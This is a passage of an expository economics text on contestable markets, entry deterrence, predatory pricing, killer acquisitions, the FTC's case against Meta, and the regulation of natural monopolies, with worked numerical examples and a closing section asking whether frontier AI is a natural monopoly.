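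Baumol himself found a case in which no price is sustainable. Suppose customers want 100 units in one period and 200 in the next, and the only cost is building capacity. Capacity for 100 units costs 1,000 and capacity for 200 costs 1,600. Money in the second period is worth half as much as money now. The cheapest plan is to build capacity for 100 units now and add 100 later, which costs 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 in today's money.

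To keep out a firm that builds for all 200 customers in the second period, the existing firm can charge no more than 8 in that period, so it must charge at least 7 in the first to cover its costs. But at those prices, a firm that builds for 100 customers at the start and never expands would take in 700 + 400 = 1,100 and spend only 1,000. Whatever prices the cheapest producer announces, another firm can profit by displacing it, even though this wastes plant. Baumol acknowledged that his account left out a newcomer's fear that the existing firm would cut its price in response.

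### A small sunk cost

Stiglitz based his criticism on that fear. Suppose that, in the hired-machine example, a newcomer also has to spend 10 on advertising, which it cannot recover. If the existing firm can cut its price to 30 as soon as a rival appears, the newcomer could never earn back the 10. It therefore stays out, and the price remains at 60, as in the earlier Bertrand example with an entry cost of 100.

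The same would be true if the advertising cost 1 or 0.01. Stiglitz proved that when firms compete fiercely on price after entry, any sunk cost above zero can protect the full monopoly price. Entry is less of a threat to the existing firm when newcomers expect fiercer competition.

A slow response restores some of the threat, because the newcomer can earn a profit until the price falls. The existing firm then has to choose a price that earns it no more than 10 in profit over that time. The table shows the highest such price, ignoring interest.

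| Time the firm needs to cut its price | Highest price that keeps newcomers out |
|---|---|
| One day | 60 |
| One week | 40.5 |
| One month | 32.1 |
| Six months | 30.3 |

Contestability theory works best where firms can set up a business faster than they can change a price. Stiglitz thought firms could usually change prices faster, and cited airlines, whose fares typically drop very quickly after a rival arrives and rise quickly after it leaves.

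The threat of entry can waste money without helping consumers. If a monopolist's plant will wear out in ten years, a rival could build one shortly before then and take over the market. The monopolist can prevent this by replacing its own plant early. Consumers still pay the monopoly price, and the monopolist spends part of its profit on plant that stands idle.

William Shepherd criticized the theory on other grounds in 1984, and suggested "ultra-free entry" as a more accurate name. He argued that two of its assumptions conflict. The first is that a newcomer could take the existing firm's whole market, which is necessary for the threat of entry to discipline the firm. The second is that the firm would not react while this happened. A firm that might overlook losing a few customers would probably react before it lost them all. Shepherd (1995) repeated this objection in *Contestability vs. Competition*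 and also argued that small imperfections undermine the theory.

Baumol had already conceded in 1982 that perfectly contestable markets are no more common than perfectly competitive ones, and offered the theory mainly as a benchmark. Baumol and Willig took a similar position in *Contestability* (1986), arguing that the theory had rightly justified deregulation or exemption from antitrust law in some special situations, and had elsewhere given regulators tools for controlling market power. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up a lot, because a regulator who uses the benchmark to work out that the price ought to be 30 still has to find out whether the threat of entry will bring it there.

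Baumol guessed that actual industries come fairly close to the lowest-cost structure, since no market economy has 10,000 car makers. He may be right about that even if the theory is wrong about prices. In the example, one firm with one machine is the cheapest way to supply the market whether it charges 30 or 60.

### Why economists expected airlines to be contestable

Airlines were the theory's most prominent test case. Until the late 1970s, an American airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly a new route, and a decision often took two years or more. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 removed most of these controls.

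Bailey and Panzar (1981) argued in *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation* that many routes were natural monopolies, meaning that one airline could serve them more cheaply than two, because large planes cost less per passenger. On a 1,500-mile flight that was three-quarters full, the cost per passenger was $81 in a plane with 162 seats and $69 in one with 380. Of the 1,686 routes that the larger airlines served in January 1980, 1,161 had nonstop flights from only one of those airlines. But most passengers travelled on the busier routes, where more than one airline had permission to fly.

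Bailey was a member of the board carrying out the deregulation, and she and Panzar did not think these monopolies needed regulating. An airline that gives up a route can fly its planes somewhere else. The largest sunk cost is the airport, and cities pay for that. Airlines did enter and leave routes, adding 449 nonstop services and dropping 332 in the year to July 1979.

Most of the 449 additions connected two airports where the airline already operated, and only nine required it to set up at both. Bailey and Panzar concluded that starting a new service is relatively easy once an airline has a station at an airport. By the same evidence, airlines without a station there were much weaker potential entrants.

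The early fares gave the theory partial support. On medium and long routes served by the smaller regional airlines, Bailey and Panzar found fares consistent with nearly perfect contestability, which they credited to the large national airlines that could have entered. On the national airlines' own routes, fares changed when a competitor actually arrived. That would not happen in a perfectly contestable market, because the threat of entry would already have brought fares down to cost. An unusual shortage of planes in those years also made planes more valuable, so Bailey and Panzar could not use profits to judge how competitive a route was.

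### What happened when Southwest came near

To measure the effect of a threat, researchers have to observe it separately from actual entry. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2008) does this using the growth of Southwest, a low-cost airline. In October 2006, for example, Southwest began flying from Washington Dulles. It already flew from Cleveland, but did not yet fly between the two. United and Continental flew that route and could see that Southwest might soon start.

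On American routes from 1993 to 2004, Southwest had about an 18.5% chance per quarter of starting a route once it operated at both ends, around 70 times as high as when it operated at only one. Goolsbee and Syverson identified 704 routes that came under this threat and tracked seven major airlines' fares on them for three years before and after Southwest reached the second airport. They compared each airline's fares with its own fares on that route two to three years before Southwest's arrival.

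| Stage | Fares compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Southwest operates at both airports but does not fly the route | 17% lower |
| Southwest starts flying the route | 21% lower |
| Three or more quarters later | 29% lower |

More than half of the total reduction came before Southwest began flying the route. Fares seem to have started falling about three quarters before it began serving the second airport, perhaps because it typically announced its plans months ahead. Lower costs at the affected airports do not explain much of the drop. When Goolsbee and Syverson allowed for changes in fares on other routes from the same airports, the drop shrank only from 17% to 15%. Airlines also did not cut their fares from Chicago's O'Hare airport when Southwest threatened to enter a route from Midway, on the other side of the city.

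Neither side of the argument fully explains these results. If the routes had been perfectly contestable, fares would already have been close to cost, because other airlines could have entered long before Southwest did. Southwest's low costs may explain part of the drop, since a potential entrant with lower costs lowers the sustainable price. But then the threat alone should have produced the whole reduction, and fares fell roughly another 15% between the threat and the later period of actual competition. If airlines could instead safely wait to cut fares until a rival arrived, as in the advertising example, they had no reason to cut them early.

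Goolsbee and Syverson could not establish why the airlines cut fares before Southwest entered. The airlines do not appear to have added seats or flights to deter Southwest, and their planes became fuller. They may have wanted to build loyalty among their passengers, through frequent-flyer schemes for instance, before Southwest could compete for them. On 223 other routes, Southwest started flying as soon as it began serving the route's second airport, so the other airlines had little hope of keeping it out. Fares on those routes did not fall significantly beforehand, which suggests that the early cuts elsewhere were meant to deter entry, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the two groups of routes differed.

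### Replacing competitors with a threat

In the example, a single firm charges 30 when entry costs nothing, so a good price doesn't strictly require many rivals. For the threat of entry to replace those rivals, outsiders must be as capable as the existing firm, able to leave without loss, and able to enter faster than it can cut its price. The existing firm profits from making any of these conditions fail.

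Baumol concluded that a lack of entry into a concentrated industry may be a sign of good behaviour, because a firm that charges 30 gives newcomers no reason to enter. But newcomers also stay out when the firm charges 60 and entry requires a small sunk cost. To tell the two cases apart, a competition authority has to look at prices, costs and what a newcomer would lose if it failed.

Governments can strengthen or weaken the threat of entry. Baumol opposed rules that make leaving a market expensive, because a firm that cannot leave cheaply will hesitate to enter. One such rule, proposed in Congress, would have made a firm pay 52 weeks of severance and three years of taxes before closing a large plant. A government could also refund the 10 that the newcomer spends on advertising. If the existing firm then needed even an hour to respond, a price above 30 would attract a newcomer, so the existing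 firm would probably lower its price before anyone claimed the refund.

Stiglitz also considered a stranger remedy, a legal minimum price. In the Bertrand example, a minimum of 23 would let two firms sell a total of 77 units and earn 115.5 each, enough to cover the entry cost of 100. Because the law would prevent a price war, a second firm could afford to enter, and the price would fall from 60 to 23. Stiglitz doubted that either policy would work in many actual markets. Governments would struggle to identify the markets where it would, and every firm that wanted a subsidy or protection from price cuts would claim to be in one.

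## How dominant firms keep rivals out

When entry costs nothing, even a lone firm has to keep its price low, but fear of a price war can keep newcomers away and let the firm charge the monopoly price. An established firm therefore wants potential rivals to expect a price war. Threatening one may not convince them, because it would cost the firm money too.

### Making a threat credible

Suppose again that entry costs 100 in the running example and that firms choose quantities. If a rival enters, each firm makes 26.7 units and earns 711 before the entry cost.

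The established firm might announce that it will make 60 units if anyone enters. But if the rival enters and makes its 26.7 units, making 60 would push the price down to 13.3, and the established firm would lose 400 instead of earning 711. The rival can work this out, so it ignores the announcement.

The threat works if the firm can bind itself before the rival decides, for example by signing contracts to deliver 60 units at the market price. If the rival enters, its best response is to make 10 units. The price would then be 30 and the rival would earn 10 × 10 = 100, which only covers its entry cost, so it has no reason to enter. If the rival stays out, the price is 40 and the established firm earns 20 × 60 = 1,200. If the firm instead lets the rival in, the best it can do is commit to 40 units. The rival adds 20, the price is again 40, and the firm earns 800.

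The output needed to keep the rival out depends on the cost of entry.

| Entry cost | Output that keeps the rival out | Price | Established firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70 | 30 | 700 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 225 | 50 | 50 | 1,500 |
| 400 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 |

When entry costs only 25, the firm earns more, 800, by letting the rival in. When it costs 400, the ordinary monopoly output is enough to deter entry. With an entry cost of 100, consumers pay 40 whether the rival enters or not, so keeping it out leaves them no worse off than letting it in on these terms.

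Few firms can commit directly to an output, but many can build a large factory. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that a firm might deter entry by holding idle capacity that it could use if a rival appeared. Suppose the entire cost of 20 per unit is for building capacity, so running the plant costs nothing. The firm builds capacity for 60 units, produces 50, and threatens to produce all 60 if anyone enters.

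In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979), Avinash Dixit found a flaw in this argument. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Spence's result relied on an equilibrium that fails once one considers what the firm would do after entry. In the example, if a rival enters and makes 20 units, the firm could use its whole plant, which would lower the price to 20 and bring in revenue of 1,200. But it would earn 1,600 by making only 40 units and selling them at 40 each. The rival therefore expects the firm to make 40 units, however large its plant is.

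If the established firm first builds capacity for 40 units, a rival that enters would earn 400 before subtracting its entry cost. This would not deter a rival with an entry cost of 100, but it would deter one with an entry cost of 500, which would otherwise have entered to earn 711. With that rival deterred, the established firm can charge the monopoly price of 60. The protection costs it nothing extra, since a monopolist wants to make 40 units anyway.

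The investment also has to be irreversible. Machado points out in *The Spence Dixit model* that once the rival has entered, the first firm would like to have less capacity. If it could get its money back, it would respond to the rival's 20 units by cutting its own output from 40 to 30. Knowing this, the rival would not be deterred. A sunk cost can therefore help the firm that has already paid it, as well as discourage rivals that would have to pay it to enter.

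A low price before entry is a weaker deterrent, because the firm can change it afterwards. Roberts and Milgrom (1982), in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, note that a rational entrant who knows everything about the market would ignore the low price. But if the entrant does not know the firm's costs, a low price may persuade it that those costs are low and that competing would be unprofitable.

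### The chain-store paradox

A firm that operates in many places might fight one rival to frighten the others. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974, final version 1978), Selten showed that this reasoning is harder to justify than it looks. In his example, a chain has branches in 20 towns, and each town has one potential rival. The rivals decide in turn whether to enter, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns.

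| What happens in a town | Rival gets | Chain gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Rival enters and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters and the chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain would earn 17 × 5 = 85 if it fought the first three rivals and frightened off the other 17, but only 40 if it shared the market everywhere.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out the argument against fighting, which starts from the 20th and last town. The chain has no later rivals to frighten there, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters. That rival will enter regardless of what the chain does earlier, so fighting in the 19th town would deter nobody, and the chain shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights.

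Selten thought that sensible people would not behave this way. He concluded that explaining human strategy would require a theory of limited rationality.

Two papers instead kept the players rational and made the rivals slightly unsure of the chain's motives. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) added a small amount of uncertainty about payoffs to Selten's game. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) found that fighting early entrants can be profitable, even if each fight alone loses money, because it creates a reputation that deters later entrants.

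Suppose only two towns are left, and the rivals think there is a 30% chance that the chain's owner enjoys fighting and will always do it. In the last town, a 30% chance of a fight is not enough to deter entry, because the rival gets 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average by entering and 1 by staying out. The chance would have to be at least 50% to deter entry.

An ordinary chain can use this doubt in the first of the two towns. If ordinary chains never fought there, a fight would prove that the owner enjoys fighting, and the second rival would stay out. An ordinary chain would then want to fight, because it would lose 2 now and gain 3 later. But if ordinary chains always fought, the second rival would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. In equilibrium, an ordinary chain fights 43% of the time, the rate at which a fight raises the second rival's estimate that the owner enjoys fighting from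 30% to 50%. The first rival therefore faces a 60% chance of a fight, 30% from owners who enjoy it and 30% from ordinary ones. Entering would give it only 0.8 on average, so it stays out.

Each additional town halves the doubt needed, from 50% with one town to 25% with two and 12.5% with three. With 20 towns, a 1% doubt keeps out the first 14 rivals. The chain doesn't have to fight any of them, so seeing few price wars is poor evidence that firms aren't deterring entry.

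This result depends on what the rivals are uncertain about. If they think the chain may have committed to fighting, but might misread the signs of that commitment, the paradox can return.

### Selling at a loss

Predatory pricing means selling at a loss to drive out a rival, in the hope of recovering the loss through higher prices later. John McGee argued in 1958 that this rarely makes sense. He had studied the trial record of Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court broke up in 1911 and which many people believed had ruined its competitors this way.

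Suppose two firms in the running example each earn 711 a year, and one of them cuts its price to 10. At that price, buyers want 90 units. If the rival stops production for a year, the predator has to supply all 90 and loses 900, and it also gives up the 711 it was earning. A monopoly would bring in 889 a year more than sharing the market, so the predator would need almost two years without competition to recover both amounts. But the rival could restart its factory as soon as the price rose, or sell it cheaply to someone else who would.

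McGee thought buying the rival was usually the better plan. The monopoly profit of 1,600 exceeds the two firms' combined profit of 1,422, so both owners can gain from a sale at some price. He concluded from the record that Standard Oil had mostly bought its competitors rather than ruined them.

Later economists gave several reasons why predatory pricing might still be profitable. Merger law may now prevent a dominant firm from buying its rival instead. A price war can also lower the price of buying a rival, as Malcolm Burns found in a 1986 study of the American Tobacco trust. Milgrom and Roberts argued that fighting one rival can discourage others, which is especially relevant to a company like Standard Oil that faced many local competitors.

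Predation can also work because McGee's rival can wait out the price war only if somebody pays its fixed costs in the meantime. *Predatory Pricing* includes a theory of predation through financial markets and illustrates it with cable television. Lenders often cannot tell whether a young company is losing money because it is badly run or because a competitor is selling at a loss. They may stop lending in either case, so a predator can close down an efficient firm by causing it to lose money.

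Courts have difficulty distinguishing predation from ordinary competition because both involve cutting prices and taking customers from rivals. In 1975 Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed treating prices below marginal cost as unlawful. Since marginal cost is hard to observe, they suggested using average variable cost instead, which is the total of all costs that change with output, divided by the number of units produced.

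The Supreme Court added a second requirement in *Brooke Group* (1993). The cigarette maker Liggett accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to make Liggett raise its own prices. The court held that a plaintiff must show that the price was below an appropriate measure of the defendant's costs and that the defendant had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses. Liggett lost on the second point because Brown & Williamson could have recouped its losses only if the other cigarette makers had gone along with higher prices. European courts do not require proof of recoupment.

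*Predatory Pricing* proposes keeping both requirements and also considering whether the market's structure makes predation feasible and whether there is evidence of a predatory scheme. The defendant could then argue that its low price was efficient, for instance because it expanded the market.

A cost test misses some ways of driving out a rival because a firm can do so without selling below its own cost. An established firm with a unit cost of 20 can cut its price from 60 to 29, wait for a newcomer with a unit cost of 30 to leave, and then return to 60. Consumers would have been better off if the less efficient newcomer had stayed, provided its presence kept the price well below 60. But a court that punished the cut to 29 might also discourage firms from lowering their prices when they face new competition, so the cost test is a reasonable compromise, even though it doesn't reliably identify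 exclusion.

### Raising a rival's costs

A firm can also gain by raising its rival's production costs, a strategy Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed in 1983. For example, one of two Cournot competitors might sign an exclusive contract with the best supplier, which raises the other's unit cost from 20 to 30.

| | Both costs 20 | Rival's cost 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 46.7 | 50 |
| First firm's profit | 711 | 900 |
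| Rival's profit | 711 | 400 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,422 | 1,250 |

The first firm would pay up to 189 for this contract even if the rival stayed in business. Unlike a firm that uses predatory pricing, it doesn't have to take a loss and hope to recover it later. If the rival also has fixed costs of 500 a year, it will eventually close, and the first firm's profit will rise to 1,600.

Some methods raise everyone's costs but hurt rivals more. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a claim that large coal companies had agreed with the miners' union on wages that smaller mines could not afford. The large companies used more machinery and needed fewer workers per ton. Smith's manufacturers lobbied for a ban on imports for a similar purpose.

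These practices are hard to police because many have legitimate uses. For example, an exclusive contract may give a supplier the security to invest in better equipment.

### Buying a future rival

Under Cournot competition, a newcomer with an entry cost of 100 would make a net profit of 611, and its entry would cut the established firm's profit from 1,600 to 711, a loss of 889. The established firm can therefore offer more for the newcomer's business than anyone who would run it as a competitor.

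A dominant firm may also have no use for what it buys. Suppose a start-up is developing a method that would lower the cost per unit from 20 to 10, and finishing the work would cost 500. As an independent competitor, the start-up would earn 1,111 before that expense, so it would finish the project. A monopolist that owned the method would gain only 425, as in the earlier example about research, so it would abandon the project. It would still buy the start-up, because competing against the new method would reduce its profit from 1,600 to 544. Any purchase price between 611 and 1,056 would leave both firms better off, but consumers would pay 60 per unit instead of 43.3.

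*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looks for purchases of this kind among pharmaceutical companies. Its main example is Questcor, which had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it.

To find out how common such cases are, "Killer Acquisitions" tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies before and after any change of owner. A project counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same kind of illness that worked through the same biological mechanism. After an acquisition, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue than acquired projects that didn't overlap, though the two groups had developed at similar rates beforehand. The drop was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs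 and where the buyer's own patent was far from expiring, because a new competitor would hurt the buyer most there.

There are more innocent explanations for these results, and Cunningham and her co-authors tested several of them:

- Buyers might keep only the best of several projects, but the drop also appeared when the acquired company had just one drug.
- They might want the technology, but their later drugs were not chemically closer to the ones they had bought.
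- They might want the scientists, but only 22% of the inventors went on to work for the buyer, and those who did were no more productive than before.
- The projects might already have been failing, but their development had not slowed before the sale, and the companies did not sell for less.

Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the value at which companies must notify American competition authorities. Those deals led to more cancellations and fewer launches.

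Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year. They infer the motive from what happened to the projects, so this share is less certain than the drop in development. They consider the overall effect on welfare ambiguous. The hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start new drug projects, but it may also encourage them to imitate existing drugs whose makers will pay to stop the competition.

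### The Meta case

A dominant firm can remove a competitor by buying it, even if it keeps the competitor's product running. Facebook, now called Meta, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, and kept both running. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two main American competition authorities, let both purchases go ahead. In 2020 the FTC sued, claiming that Facebook had bought the companies to protect a monopoly in social networking among friends.

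Meta won the FTC's monopoly case against it in November 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the FTC had to prove that Meta has monopoly power now, because the statute lets it seek an injunction only against a current or imminent violation. Judge James Boasberg found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube, which leaves it with about 30% of the time people spend in the market. Without YouTube, its share would be 54%, which he also considered too low. Only 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook, and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram, now goes to looking at posts from friends.

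The judge did not decide whether the purchases were anticompetitive, and nobody knows what Instagram would have become as an independent company. TikTok's success since it arrived in the United States in 2018 shows that buying two potential rivals did not protect Meta from a third. But the purchases may still have reduced the competition Meta faced before then, and under this ruling the FTC cannot win an injunction over a monopoly that no longer exists.

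The FTC has appealed, arguing that the court should have considered whether Meta had a monopoly when the suit began (Koenig 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

### Why competition does not sustain itself

A monopoly usually earns more than competing firms earn combined, so competitors have an incentive to eliminate each other. An optimizer that makes better products to raise its profit will also remove rivals when that is cheaper.

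Buying out potential rivals is more expensive when there are more of them. If two start-ups could each enter the market at a cost of 100, each could hold out for the 611 it would earn, after that cost, as the only newcomer. Buying both would leave the established firm with 1,600 − 1,222 = 378, less than the 400 it would earn by competing with them. But if it could raise the entry cost above 711, neither start-up would enter and it would not have to buy either. Many potential competitors protect a market only as long as the established firm cannot cheaply deter them all at once, so competition usually also needs laws against exclusion.

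## Natural monopoly and its regulation

Laws against exclusion can keep a market open to rivals, but in some industries a second firm would be wasteful. Two water companies serving the same street would need two sets of pipes. Joskow (2005) points out in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies* that American antitrust law does not forbid a monopoly that arises from technology. Governments have therefore tried to control such firms in other ways.

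### When one firm is cheapest

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of making Q units, then

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

however the output is split between two firms, and the same is true of three or more. The definition depends on costs and on how much people want to buy. A market can be a natural monopoly while several firms are competing in it.

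The hired machine in the discussion of entry is the simplest case of natural monopoly. The machine costs 700 a year and each unit costs another 20, so two firms always spend 700 more than one to make the same output. Average cost therefore falls as output grows. Falling average cost is enough to make a market a natural monopoly, but it isn't necessary. Joskow describes a firm whose total cost is 1 + q², where q is output. Its average cost is lowest at one unit and rises after that, yet one firm can make 1.2 units for 2.44, while two firms splitting that output equally would spend 2.72. Two firms become cheaper only above about 1.41 units, so growth in demand can end a natural monopoly.

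Setting the price is difficult because the firm would lose 700 a year and close if it charged the efficient price, which is the marginal cost of 20. The break-even price of 30 keeps the firm in business and reduces the deadweight loss from 800 under monopoly pricing to 50.

A connection fee can sometimes avoid even that loss. Suppose the buyers are ten identical households, each of which would buy eight units at a price of 20 and gain a surplus of 320. The firm could charge each household a fee of 70 a year plus 20 per unit, which would cover its costs without discouraging anyone from using more. But if some households gained less than 70, the fee would drive them away.

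All these solutions require someone to know that the machine costs 700 and a unit costs 20. The firm knows these costs best, and it profits if others believe they are higher.

### Public ownership

A government that owned the firm could charge 20 and pay the remaining 700 from taxes. But the managers would have little to gain from keeping costs down. If the unit cost drifted up to 24, taxpayers would pay another 320 a year and the managers' salaries might not change.

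Britain nationalized many industries in the late 1940s. According to Littlechild (2024), the Treasury financed and often subsidized them, short-term concerns dominated, and they became increasingly inefficient and short of investment. Littlechild designed the price regulation that followed privatization, so he is not a neutral source. But good managers could not have solved the investment problem he describes, because a government can save money this year by putting off repairs to the pipes, and customers may not suffer for a decade.

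### Bidding for the franchise

Harold Demsetz's *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968, reprinted in 1972) proposes that even where only one firm should operate, firms can compete for the right to be the only supplier. A city gives the franchise to whichever firm promises customers the lowest price. In the example of the hired machine, any bid above 30 leaves room for a rival to bid slightly less, so the winning bid is 30, and the city doesn't have to work out any firm's costs.

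The city has to award the franchise to the firm that offers customers the lowest price. If it sold the franchise to the highest bidder instead, firms would offer up to 900 a year for it and then charge customers 60.

The difficulties begin after the auction. Suppose the winner has to build a network that will last 30 years. Two years later, it reports that its costs have risen and asks to charge 36 instead of the 30 it bid. The city cannot easily tell whether costs have risen, and replacing the firm would mean holding another auction and transferring the network. Bidders who expect the city to give in will bid 30 to win and renegotiate later, so the winner may be the firm that negotiates best rather than the one with the lowest costs.

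With short contracts, no one has to predict costs 30 years ahead. But a firm that might lose the franchise in three years has little reason to invest in the network unless the next holder has to pay a fair price for it. Setting that price requires inspecting the firm's accounts, which the auction was supposed to make unnecessary.

In *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), Williamson aimed to separate activities where markets can work fairly well from those where some kind of regulation is unavoidable. He and Victor Goldberg argued that the problems of regulation are inherent in long-term investment under uncertainty, so a franchise may handle them worse than a regulator would. Williamson's evidence was the trouble Oakland, California, had with bids to provide cable television.

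*Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that the same problems did not arise when London Underground sought bids for a 30-year contract to run, maintain and renew its electricity network. This shows that a long franchise can work, but the conditions were favourable because London Underground was buying electricity distribution for its own trains and would notice poor service itself. A city that buys cable television for thousands of households has less direct experience of the service.

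### Limiting the rate of return

A regulator can instead let the firm cover its operating costs and earn a set percentage on its capital. This ensures the firm can pay for its network and directly limits its profit. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that such a firm will not produce as cheaply as it could.

Suppose investors require a return of 10% and the regulator allows 12%. The firm can serve its customers with either of two plants.

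| | Smaller plant | Larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages per year | 300 | 250 |
| Return that investors require (10%) | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per year | 400 | 450 |
| Extra profit allowed (2%) | 20 | 40 |
| Customers pay | 420 | 490 |

The smaller plant is cheaper, but the firm builds the larger one because its profit depends on how much capital it has. If the regulator reduced the allowed return to exactly 10%, the firm would earn nothing extra from either plant and would still have no reason to prefer the cheaper one.

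The firm may also expand into other regulated markets where it loses money. Suppose it can enter a neighbouring market with another 1,000 of capital and lose 10 a year there. Its allowed profit rises by 20, so it raises prices in its original market enough to cover the loss and collect the extra 20. A rival that could have served the new market more cheaply may have to leave. Averch and Johnson applied their model to the American telephone and telegraph industry and found that it helped explain the companies' behaviour.

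Researchers have looked for this bias mainly among electric utilities. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) lists four studies, published between 1974 and 1978, that found utilities used too much capital for the electricity they produced. Other tests have given mixed results. One reason may be that, in practice, regulators set prices and leave them in place until the next review. Between reviews, a firm that wastes capital pays for the waste itself.

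### Capping prices

Price caps are designed to use that delay. In February 1983, before the privatization of British Telecom (BT), Littlechild recommended one in *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability*. BT's prices could rise each year by no more than the retail price index minus a set number, X. If inflation was 5% and X was 3, BT could raise its prices by up to 2% and keep any savings beyond those the cap required.

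Green (1997), in *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*, explains why the price cap appealed to Littlechild. It was simple to monitor and left the regulator little discretion, which reduced the risk of capture, where a regulator ends up serving the firm. It also let BT change the balance of its prices. Littlechild hoped that competition would soon make the cap unnecessary.

Within days of the report's release, Tim Eggar, a member of Parliament, worried that the formula assumed BT was already reasonably efficient and that equipment would not become much cheaper, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1983). He asked whether officials should have reserve powers to investigate BT's costs. If those costs were going to fall by 6% a year whatever BT did, an X of 3 would give it a growing profit for no effort.

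Regulators therefore reset caps from time to time, which weakens the incentive to cut costs. Suppose the firm with the hired machine faces a cap of 30 and can lower its unit cost from 20 to 18 with a one-time investment of 300. This would save it 140 a year. If the next review is five years away, the firm saves 700 by then, so it invests. At the review, the regulator sees the lower cost and cuts the price to about 27.7. A firm that found the same improvement a year before the review would save only 140 before the price cut, less than the 300 it would spend, so it would wait until after the review.

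British regulators reviewed the price caps on electricity distributors every five years. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* warned of a "subtle link" between price caps and rate-of-return regulation. If each review sets prices to give the company a normal return on its capital, the cap is rate-of-return regulation with a five-year delay. A longer delay gives the company a stronger reason to cut costs but lets prices move further from costs. A cap also gives the company a reason to save money by letting service get worse, unless the regulator monitors quality.

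After privatization, British Gas's price cap let the company pass on the cost of gas, which made up nearly half its costs. The cap set an X of 2% a year on the rest of the price, which lowers that part by almost 10% in real terms over five years. Green reports that the cost of gas fell significantly in the following years and that consumers benefited straight away, so passing costs through worked as intended. But British Gas did not control the price of gas, so the saving doesn't show whether the cap made the company more efficient.

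Governments have also reduced the part of an industry that needs regulating. Joskow describes how they opened electricity generation and long-distance telephone calls to competition while continuing to regulate the local networks. Competing generators still have to use the same wires, so the regulator must set the terms on which the owner gives them access. An owner that also generates electricity would prefer terms that put its rivals at a disadvantage.

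### What a regulator needs

These remedies all assume an overseer with three powers over the firm:

- **To observe it.** A rate-of-return regulator has to see what the firm spends on capital and whether it needed to spend it. A price cap requires less information between reviews but nearly as much at each one.
- **To compel it.** The firm must lose more by breaking a price limit than it gains. In the running example it gains 900 a year by charging 60 instead of 30, so a fine of 100 would not be enough.
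- **To replace it.** A franchise holder keeps its promises partly because the city can find another supplier. A government that cannot keep the water running without the present company has to be careful about threatening it.

Weakness in one power can undermine the others. Oakland, for example, had trouble making its supplier keep to the contract because the city would have struggled to replace it. Joskow adds that regulating a natural monopoly can cost more than leaving it alone, since firms respond to rules in expensive and unexpected ways.

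### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Training one of the most capable AI models costs far more than using it to answer one more question. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in a 2024 working paper that the market could therefore end up with one or a few firms. Their summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Neural Network Effects*, put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and cited forecasts that it would reach a billion within a few years. A company can also adapt the same model for many industries, which spreads the training cost further.

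Korinek and Vipra described several ways a lead can grow. A better model attracts more users, whose data can improve it. People become used to one system and do not want to switch. A company might also use its best AI to develop the next one faster than its rivals can.

In October 2024, however, competition was intense. Fourteen companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 19 months earlier, and some observers thought the leading companies were barely covering their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition. But low prices do not prove that a market has room for many firms. Two firms with hired machines would also cut the price to 20, and each would lose 700 a year until one left the market.

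Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that AI's fixed costs are too small relative to the size of the market to make it a natural monopoly. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, in a year when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue.

By the strict definition this is wrong, because one firm can produce the same output at lower cost than two whenever there is a fixed cost and each unit costs the same to make. But the ratio does determine how much harm competition does. The table gives total surplus in the running example for three levels of fixed cost. In the middle column, Cournot competitors enter as long as they can cover their costs.

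| Fixed cost per firm | One firm, price equal to average cost | Cournot competition | One firm, monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2,450 | 1,444 (2 firms) | 1,700 |
| 200 | 2,997 | 2,272 (4 firms) | 2,200 |
| 10 | 3,190 | 2,955 (24 firms) | 2,390 |

The market is a natural monopoly in every row. With a fixed cost of 700, competing firms waste so much on extra machines that total surplus is lower than under an unregulated monopolist. With a fixed cost of 10, total surplus under competition is within 8% of what a perfect regulator could achieve, without any regulation.

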